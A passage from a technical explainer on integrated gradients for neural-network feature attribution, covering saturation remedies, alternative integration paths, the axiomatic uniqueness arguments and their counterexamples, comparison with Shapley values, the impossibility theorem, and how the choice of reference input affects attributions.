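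Something similar happens in image networks. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found gradients about ten times larger than the slope of the output along the line. Because the gradients at different steps tend to point in similar directions, their irrelevant parts add up over many steps instead of averaging out.

Much of this happens after the output has levelled off. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the precursor to the integrated gradients paper, showed that the deepest layers of an image network barely change over the last 40% of the line. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) split the line at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change, which for Inception v3 was at α = 0.28 on average. The rest of the line contributed only 10% of the change in output, but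 its attributions were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part. For two other networks, the ratio was about 1.8. So integrated gradients includes the region where the output rises, but that region may not dominate the result.

Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the first stretch of the line, so the attributions sum to 90% of the difference in output. These attributions were less sensitive to small changes in the image than those from the full line, and did better on a masking test. For language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a problem at the other end of the line, where large gradients near a zero reference dominate the integral.

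Other remedies keep the whole line but weight its points differently. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average over references placed along the line, which amounts to multiplying the gradient at each point by α. They prove that this cuts the variance due to random gradient noise to a third. However, the attributions also shrink. For a linear model they halve, while the typical size of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes larger relative to the attributions. The method also gives more weight to the end of the line, where Miglani and colleagues found the least useful gradients. In the running example it gives (0.25, 1, 1), which moves x1's attribution back towards the zero given by the vanilla gradient.

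Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, change how each step's change in output is divided among the features. They split the step into a part along the gradient, which changes the output, and a part perpendicular to it, which doesn't, and discard the second as noise. Each feature then gets a share proportional to its squared derivative. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* treats this as one of many possible weightings and notes that ordinary integrated gradients roughly corresponds to using the derivative without squaring it.

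Yang and colleagues report clear improvements across 11 image classifiers. But squaring gives more weight to any steep slope, positive or negative. With the extra term 10(x4 − x5), their rule would give x4 and x5 nearly 2 units each and leave almost nothing for the other three features. It is also debatable whether the original 10 and −10 are noise, since changing either feature alone would shift the output by 10.

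### Other paths from the reference to the input

The line doesn't have to be straight. For any smooth path γ(α) from x' to x, the attribution is

IG_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα

where γ_i′(α) is the rate at which feature i moves. The completeness proof works as before, so the total is the same for every path, but its division among the features can change. If x2 in the running example moves all the way to 1 before x3 starts, x2 gets nothing, because x3 is still 0 while it moves, and x3 gets all 3 units. If x3 moves first, x2 gets them.

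Guided IG chooses the path as it goes, to avoid large gradients. At each step it takes the pixels that haven't reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives. Kapishnikov and colleagues also include an option to make the path return to the straight line at fixed points, called anchors, so that it doesn't pass through images too unlike the training data. Because each step depends on the previous one, the gradients for a single image can't be computed in parallel. The computed attributions may also be far from complete: Swain and Singhi measured an average error of 61% even with 128 steps. The order in which features move also affects their attributions. In the running example, x2 and x3 both start with a derivative of zero, so without anchors, whichever moves ahead first gets almost nothing and the other gets nearly all 3 units.

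Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) defines the path by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, using Gaussian weights whose width shrinks to zero. The blurred copy replaces a separate reference input, though the user must still choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove the information. Blurring creates no new light or dark spots, whereas a straight-line path from a random-noise image can introduce features that the original doesn't contain. The path also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises an object. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge built up while the image was still quite blurred, while most of it for a Maltese dog built up as the finer detail appeared.

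Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced Spectral IG, which adds the image's strongest patterns first, in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. The method treats the difference x − x' in each colour channel as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... Pattern i starts to appear at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_i/σ_1) and reaches full strength when α has increased by a further ω. They set ω to 0.4; setting it to 1 gives the straight-line path. In photographs, the strong patterns usually hold the overall structure and the weak ones hold fine texture and noise, so the path runs from coarse to fine.

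Kim and colleagues compared the methods at 200 steps on three image datasets and three networks. On a score that combines insertion and deletion, Spectral IG beat both the straight-line path and Guided IG in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and beat Blur IG in seven. Spectral IG took about 16% longer than the straight-line path. They caution that ordering the patterns optimally doesn't guarantee that the attributions reflect the model. In a small trial on text, the method approached ordinary integrated gradients only when ω was large.

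### The original applications

Sundararajan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on five networks, including the question classifier that linked "charles" to yes-or-no answers. The attributions for that classifier also suggested a plausible new rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer. For the translation model, the attributions matched German words to their English sources, such as "morgen" to "morning". For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions concentrated on a few apparent lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggested that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. For an object-recognition network, the team judged the maps better than gradient × input at showing distinctive features. These results all look sensible, but the team assessed them mostly by eye.

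The chemistry application gave firmer evidence, because the team could check the attributions against the network's design. The networks predicted whether a molecule is active against a biological target, such as a protein, from features of its atoms and of pairs of atoms. In one network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The team found that the architecture did not fully combine the atom features with the pair features, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to. The vanilla gradient would probably have been equal for these atoms too, since a model that treats two atoms alike should have equal slopes for them.

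## What the axioms establish about integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have, because they did not trust that experiments could distinguish good methods from bad ones. When a test gave an odd result, they could not tell whether the attribution method, the model or the altered inputs used in the test had caused it.

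### The six axioms

| Axiom | Test | Vanilla gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature's attribution is not zero | Fails |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If the output never depends on a feature, its attribution is zero | Passes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | Passes |
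| Linearity | The attribution for a·f1 + b·f2 is a times that for f1 plus b times that for f2 | Passes |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x') | Fails |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they are equal in the input and equal in the reference, they get equal attributions | Passes |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. The vanilla gradient fails sensitivity (a) and completeness because of saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises by 1 between the reference 0 and the input 2, but the derivative at 2 is 0.

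For integrated gradients, completeness guarantees sensitivity (a). The method gives zero to features that don't differ from the baseline, so if only one feature differs, it must receive the whole difference in the prediction. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness doesn't guarantee sensitivity (a) for every method. A rule that always gave the whole difference to the first feature would be complete, but it would fail sensitivity (a) when a change in only the second feature altered the prediction.

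Implementation invariance excludes some well-known alternatives to integrated gradients. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) always have the same output. At the input (3, 1) with a zero reference, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass contributions backwards through the layers, give the two networks different attributions. The axiom covers only the output the user chose to explain, so it does not address the shifted logits described earlier.

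Linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) determine part of the attribution in the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3. Linearity lets us attribute the two parts separately and add the results. The first part depends only on x1, so x1 gets that part's full change of 1. The 3 units from the product go to x2 and x3, and these three axioms allow any split that adds up to 3, even 10 and −7. Methods that satisfy these axioms can therefore differ only in how they divide the effects of interactions.

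In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider even these three axioms too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies the axioms and the model is smooth, each feature's attribution equals the gradient for that feature at any point one chooses, times the feature's change from the reference, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model have only small effects on the attribution, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. But their bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, so it may do little to limit the remainder for a strongly curved model that takes large images as input.

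### The uniqueness argument of 2017

The original argument for integrated gradients has two steps. Sundararajan and colleagues first claim that path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the reference to the input, are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. They cite a cost-sharing theorem that Friedman published in 2004. In cost sharing, f is the cost of a project as a function of what each participant demands, and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing rule, published in 1974.

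They then claim that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the product x1·x2, the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). In the unit square, the attribution for x1 is the area below the path and the attribution for x2 is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature 0.5. A path that bulges to one side gives them unequal shares, although they play identical roles. An S-shaped path could still have equal areas, so the general proof uses a function that varies only on a stretch of the path where one feature's value is larger than the other's.

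### Counterexamples to both steps

Neither step holds as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that greater demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a network's output can fall as an input increases, and that attributions can be negative. Without Friedman's assumptions, the axioms also allow paths that double back.

Suppose the path for x1·x2 goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x1's is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output. This can't happen on a monotone path, where each feature moves only towards its final value, or with an average over such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues intended the paths to be monotone, although their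 formal definition doesn't require it. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only to features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. Lerma and Lucas construct paths that are straight when features meet this condition and curved otherwise. Another counterexample moves the features one after another, starting with the one that changes most, and moves tied features together. In the running example, x3 moves first, followed by x1 and x2, and the attributions are (1, 3, 0). This method satisfies all six axioms, which don't require an equal split between x2 and x3 because x2 is 1 and x3 is 3.

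Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest path.

### Repairing the uniqueness claim

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show which extra axioms make the argument work. One is non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as features move from the reference towards the input, no attribution may be negative. This rules out the loop around the square and gives a precise version of the first step:

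*Theorem.* Consider models that are real-analytic, meaning locally equal to their Taylor series, on a box of possible inputs. An attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity if and only if, for each input and reference, it is a weighted average of path methods over monotone paths, with weights that don't depend on the model.

The second step needs affine scale invariance, meaning that converting a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. If every feature differs from its reference value, we can rescale the features so that the reference is all zeros and the input is all ones. Symmetry then requires every pair of features to move together along the path. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both axioms. A rule that moves the feature with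 the largest change first violates affine scale invariance, because converting units can alter which change is largest.

Other characterisations in the paper don't assume a path method. One uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares feature i in one model with feature j in another. If the first model's derivative for i is no greater than the second model's derivative for j everywhere between the reference and the input, then i must not get more attribution per unit of change than j. Unchanged features must get zero attribution. For real-analytic models, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b).

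Another characterisation of integrated gradients uses proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. This rule is natural for investors who pay into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems less natural for machine learning.

The results extend to ReLU networks wherever integrated gradients exists. It doesn't exist, for example, for max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the partial derivatives are undefined at every point on that line.

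*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research about attribution inside networks, derives the straight-line path from a different axiom. The axiom requires that if we rotate the coordinates so that the input lies along a single axis, that axis gets the whole attribution. This is reasonable for a hidden layer, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary, but less so for a table with separate columns for age and blood pressure. The argument also relies on Friedman's theorem, so it has the same gap as the 2017 version.

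### Shapley values and the minimum of two features

The main rival to integrated gradients among methods with these properties is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start at the reference and switch the features to their input values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in output when its turn comes, over all d! orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

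Here S ranges over the sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their input values and the others have their reference values. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on Shapley values. Each order traces a monotone path, so the Shapley value is an average over d! monotone paths, and it satisfies all six axioms in the table.

The Shapley value can still disagree sharply with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on min(x1, x2), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x1 is the smaller feature, so the derivative is 1 with respect to x1 and 0 with respect to x2, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change from their reference values to their input values. In each order, the first feature to change has no effect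 because the other is still 0, so the second gets the full credit of 1. The average is (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose x1 counts left gloves and x2 counts right gloves, so their minimum is the number of pairs. With one left glove and three right gloves, integrated gradients gives all the credit for the pair to the left glove, which is scarcer. The Shapley value credits both piles equally, because neither makes a pair without the other. The results differ because the Shapley value adds each pile whole, while integrated gradients adds both gradually and in proportion. If the four gloves were added one at a time in random order, the left glove would complete a pair unless it came first, so it would get 3/4 of the credit and the three right gloves would share 1/4. Dividing the features into ever smaller steps moves the Shapley value towards integrated gradients. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) derives a limit of this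 kind.

Both methods satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms don't determine which of these answers is right. Requiring a single path or symmetric monotonicity would select integrated gradients, but anyone who thinks the two piles deserve equal credit can reject that requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

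In some examples, integrated gradients looks more sensible than the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a function equivalent to x1^100 · x2, with a zero reference and both features equal to 2. The Shapley value divides the output equally between the features, while integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101 because x1 accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. They find the second division more equitable, but doubt that a single best method exists. In cost sharing, no method can have every desirable property.

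For images, computation may matter more than theory in choosing between integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Switching 10,000 pixels from reference to input one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 model runs, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that the Shapley value's mixtures of input and reference pixels would cause errors, because the model has seen nothing like them in training.

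### The impossibility theorem

An attribution can satisfy the axioms and still be an unreliable guide to how the prediction changes when a feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients, expected gradients and SHAP.

A user who sees the attribution may want to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether raising a feature would make approval more or less likely. A radiologist might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

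The theorem assumes that at least some of the references lie outside the range of values the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks are. Under these assumptions, for any rule that uses the attribution to choose between the two descriptions, the worst-case probabilities of being right when each description is true add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

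A single feature x that moves from 0 to 1 shows why. Suppose one model is f(x) = x, and the other rises as 2x until x = 0.75 and then falls as 3 − 2x. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 1 in both models. But if x increases slightly beyond 1, the first output rises and the second falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

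The vanilla gradient does distinguish the two models, because their derivatives are 1 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it reliably detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, a task on which complete and linear methods do no better than guessing.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attributions that are complete and linear. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms, so the theorem doesn't show that they conflict, though Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

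The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the models a·x^n − x at x = 1, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For references whose average x^n is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope differ in sign in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They measured the effect of moving each tested feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

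Parts of this experiment put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, and few people who use heatmaps care about the effect of a single pixel. The test of direction also relied on the assumption that a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output. But integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by x_j − x'_j, so the sign flips for any feature below its reference value, even in a linear model. This probably helps explain why, on tabular data, setting the reference to the mean generally did worse than setting it to each feature's minimum.

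Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature matters locally, one can try n random values within δ and flag the feature if the output changes. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. The test never flags a feature that has no effect, and it detects an effect of size ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

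If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. In an example with a ten-pixel watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output with more than 90% probability.

### Replies and limits

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. It also doesn't contradict the fact that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference.

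Some researchers have responded by changing the kind of attribution. *Prospector Heads* (2024) gives up completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not apply to it, but that does not by itself show that its attributions are reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

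Using the vanilla gradient instead helps only with very local questions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the user still considers possible. They prove that the gradient at one input is not informative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable, since the model could do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or is assured that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply such information with their explanations.

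## The reference input: what a single "missing" value assumes

Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms with every reference input, so the axioms don't help anyone choose one. Sarpong and Commey summarize the choice as "Compared to what?" The attributions explain why the output is f(x) and not f(x'), so changing the reference x' changes what they explain.

In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3, the input (2, 1, 3) had attributions (1, 1.5, 1.5) with the reference (0, 0, 0). With the reference (1, 1, 1), the attributions are (0, 0, 2). They sum to 2 because the output is 4 at the input and 2 at the reference. The first feature gets 0 because f does not change with x1 between 1 and 2, and the second gets 0 because x2 is 1 in both the reference and the input.

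### Features that match the reference get zero

The factor (x_i − x'_i) gives zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference, however strongly the model relies on it.

Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows day or night, and its score for "night" is 1 minus the average brightness, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. In one night photograph, 90% of the pixels are black sky and 10% are white street lamps, so the score is 0.9. The attributions for this score depend on the reference.

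| Reference | Score at the reference | Black sky | White lamps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| White | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

With a black reference, the dark sky gets no attribution, even though it causes the high score. The lamps get all of the attribution, which is negative. This correctly explains why the photograph scores slightly lower than a completely black image, but most people would rather know why the model chose "night", and the black reference explains little about that.

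*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same effect in Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black reference, the attribution map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Pixels close to the reference colour also get less attribution, because the factor shrinks in proportion to the difference between the pixel and the reference.

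Sturmfels and colleagues also give the medical example of a model that predicts a patient's risk and has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a reference of all zeros, a fatal blood sugar of 0 would get no attribution. Zero is a poor reference for healthy patients too. If raising blood sugar from 0 to a normal level lowers the predicted risk by 0.8, and blood sugar doesn't interact with the other features, the normal level gets an attribution of −0.8. Blood sugar then appears to be strongly protective, but only because the patient is being compared with someone whose blood sugar is 0.

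Giving zero attribution to a feature that matches the reference makes sense if the reference really represents missing information, because a missing feature should get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues accept this and consider it central to what a reference is. But black pixels and low blood sugar are often informative. A zero attribution can mean that the model ignores the feature, that the feature matches the reference, or that its positive and negative effects cancel along the line from the reference to the input. Repeating the calculation with a different reference helps distinguish the second case from the others.

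### The usual choices

Each common reference implies a different meaning of "missing". The last column of the table describes the images halfway between the reference and a photograph. Integrated gradients evaluates the model on images like these.

| Reference | What replaces a missing feature | What gets little or no attribution | Images along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Zero brightness | Dark pixels | Dimmed copies |
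| Mean | The feature's average | Features near their average | Faded copies with low contrast |
| Blurred copy | An average of the surrounding pixels | Smooth areas | Soft-focus copies |
| Random noise | A random value | Pixels that happen to match the noise | Copies covered in static |
| Maximally distant image | The far end of the pixel's range | No pixel, as far as the factor is concerned | Negatives, then faded copies |
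| Counterfactual | The value in a similar input without the evidence for the class | Everything the two inputs share | Mixtures of two similar, realistic inputs |

Black is the usual default for images. Sundararajan and colleagues chose it because a black image contains no objects. They note that an image of pure noise also contains no objects, but black may give cleaner maps of edges.

The mean is a common reference for tables, where zero is often an impossible value, but the mean can be impossible too. In a table of patients, for example, the mean may be 0.5 for sex, coded 0 or 1, and 1.3 for number of children. Any column that takes only whole numbers also has impossible values along most of the line from the reference to the input, whichever reference one uses. For images, the mean is usually one average value per colour channel, which gives a uniform colour. Pixels of that colour then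 get no attribution, just as black pixels get none when the reference is black.

Using a blurred copy of the image as the reference matches the way people think about missing detail. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who delete parts of an image by blurring them. But this reference biases attribution towards fine detail, because blurring changes pixels along an edge much more than pixels in a smooth area. A pixel in the middle of a clear sky barely changes, so it gets almost no attribution. The blurred copy may also still contain evidence for the class, as with the steel arch bridge in the Blur IG example.

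With random noise as the reference, the pixels that get very little attribution are scattered across the image instead of sharing one colour. If each grey pixel in the reference is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it has about a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of the photograph's value. A new draw of the noise changes which pixels are affected. A variant adds Gaussian noise to the photograph and uses the result as the reference. The difference x_i − x'_i is then the noise with its sign reversed, so in a linear model the sign of each pixel's attribution is random. Averaging over many draws of uniform noise prevents pixels from losing attribution because of a single draw, and expected gradients extends this approach.

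Sturmfels and colleagues constructed the maximally distant reference to remove the blind spot. It sets every pixel to whichever end of its range is further away, so each pixel differs from its reference by at least half the range. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, which contains too much information about the image to plausibly represent missing information. In an image with only two shades, 0.3 and 0.7, the reference values are 1 and 0. The images along the line are negatives until α = 0.71, when both shades become the same grey, and the original starts to appear only after that. The signs of the attributions are also unreliable. Two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51 look identical, but their references are 1 and 0, so they get opposite attributions in a linear model that gives them equal weights.

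None of these lines reliably stays within the kind of data the model was trained on. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that it would do so only if the training distribution were convex, meaning that a blend of two typical inputs is also typical. Photographs don't meet this condition, because a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Dimmed or soft-focus copies resemble photographs that people take by accident, so black and blurred references probably cause less trouble here than noise or a negative. It is still poorly understood how much unusual inputs along the line distort the attributions.

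### Does the reference have to be neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the reference is near zero, so that one can read the attributions as dividing up the output itself.

In the day-or-night example, this check would have rejected a black image, which gets the highest possible score for "night", but accepted a white one, which gets the highest possible score for "day". With two classes, a probability near 0 for one class means a probability near 1 for the other, whereas a neutral prediction gives each class 0.5. The distinction matters less with 1,000 classes, because a neutral prediction gives each class 0.001, which is already close to zero. If the user explains the difference between two logits instead of a probability, an output of zero does mean that the two classes are equally likely under the model.

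*Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that no single reference can satisfy the rule in a useful way. An input that people consider neutral may not have a score near zero. For example, the model x + 1 outputs 1 at x = 0. This does little harm, because adding a constant to a model doesn't change its derivatives or the attributions. The attributions just sum to f(x) − 1 instead of f(x).

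Their other example is the model x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, whose output is zero at x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3. Liu and colleagues worry that picking one of the three could bias the attribution. By completeness, the model's only feature gets f(x) − 0 whichever one they pick, so the choice can't bias the attribution here. The concern is justified for models with several features, because references with the same output can divide the credit differently.

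A low score also doesn't guarantee that the reference is free of content. Sundararajan and colleagues warn about adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to mislead a model. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope this way so that its score for "elephant" is zero. It would pass the check as a reference for a photograph of an elephant, but the attributions could reflect the microscope as well as the elephant. An ordinary photograph of a microscope would probably pass too. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require the reference to convey "a complete absence of signal".

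That requirement is harder to check than the score, and it depends on the task. A black image gives no information about which animal is in a photograph, but a lot about whether it is dark outside. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) tries to define an uninformative reference more precisely using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and proposes a uniform reference with maximum entropy.

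Hentschel (2026) starts from the output instead. He discusses Shapley values, which also need something to compare the input with, and argues that the user's question should determine the comparison. In his view, users most often ask why the model gives this output instead of its unconditional prediction, which is roughly what one would predict without knowing any of the features. For a model of house prices, that would be the average price, which is a more sensible neutral level than zero because every house is worth something.

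Many inputs can have that neutral output. Together they form a level set, the set of all inputs at which f has a given value. Suppose the neutral output in the running example is 2. The three references below all have that output, so each leaves 2 units to explain, but they lead to different attributions.

| Reference | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5, 2) | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
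| (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So even a perfectly neutral output doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the features. Hentschel uses real observations whose predictions are close to the neutral level, instead of a single point from the level set. This keeps the comparison realistic as well as neutral.

The idea seems best suited to models with a continuous output, where many observations have predictions near the average. It may be harder to apply to a confident classifier with two equally common classes. The average probability is then about 0.5, but nearly all individual probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The few real inputs near 0.5 are ambiguous and may be unusual in other ways.

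### How much the choice changes test scores

Kim and colleagues measured how much the reference matters while testing Spectral IG, their method that adds an image's strongest patterns first. They used the ResNet18 network and 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their metric, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Insertion adds pixels from highest to lowest attribution, and its score is high if the model's confidence in the class rises quickly. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and its score is low if the confidence falls quickly. A higher DiffID therefore means a better ranking of the pixels.

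| Method | Black reference | Mean reference | Blurred reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black reference with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of integrated gradients, without any change to the model or the path formula. It also cuts Spectral IG's lead from 0.189 to 0.010. With the mean reference, Guided IG outperforms both.

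The choice of reference also affects comparisons between methods. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues gave integrated gradients the usual black reference, while Blur IG starts from a blurred image by design. On the same network and dataset, Blur IG scored 0.312 and integrated gradients scored 0.159. With a blurred reference, integrated gradients reaches 0.304, so most of the gap may come from the starting image rather than the path.

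The results don't show that blurred references are best in general. Spectral IG does best with a black reference and worst with the blurred copy, the opposite of integrated gradients. The figures come from one network and a fairly small set of images. The paper also doesn't state which value the test used to replace removed pixels, and that choice could favour one reference over another. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred reference did particularly well in a test that removed pixels by blurring them.

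### Counterfactual references

A counterfactual is a version of the input, usually changed as little as possible, for which the model makes a different prediction. In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) describe the reference in integrated gradients as a counterfactual in general. Most references fit that description only loosely. For example, a black image changes the model's prediction but is not really a version of the photograph.

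Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose a stricter standard for medical images. The reference should have a near-neutral score for the disease, look like a realistic medical image, and be close to the input. In practice, this means an image of the same patient without the disease.

One of their reasons is the blind spot. Manometry records the pressure along a patient's oesophagus as they swallow. In some disorders the normal pressure waves are absent, so the sign of disease is a region of low values. A reference of all zeros nearly matches that region and suppresses its attribution, just as a black reference suppresses the attribution of the night sky.

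Nobody has a healthy scan of the same patient at the same moment, so the team generated one in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The method adjusts the code until the classifier classifies the image as healthy. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering the result towards a healthy image. The second method doesn't use the classifier, so it can't search for changes that merely fool the classifier.

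The team tested the references on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans in which the diseased region was already marked. They measured the share of the total attribution that fell outside that region, so a lower share is better.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
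| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| One random healthy scan | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactuals did best overall, though on chest X-rays the blurred copy slightly beat the autoencoder. Random healthy scans did not consistently improve on zeros. They are real images with no disease, but they show someone else's anatomy, so resemblance to the input seems to matter as well as realism. Zhuo and Ge's method, which derives both the reference and the path from an example of another class, did worse than zeros on all three datasets.

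Most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region, even with the best reference. On chest X-rays the share was 85%.

Geiger and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose a perfect counterfactual exists, which differs from the input only in the features responsible for the prediction. Every other feature then matches the reference and gets zero. They prove further that the error from using another reference b is at most a constant times its distance from the perfect counterfactual:

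‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ C · ‖b − CF*‖

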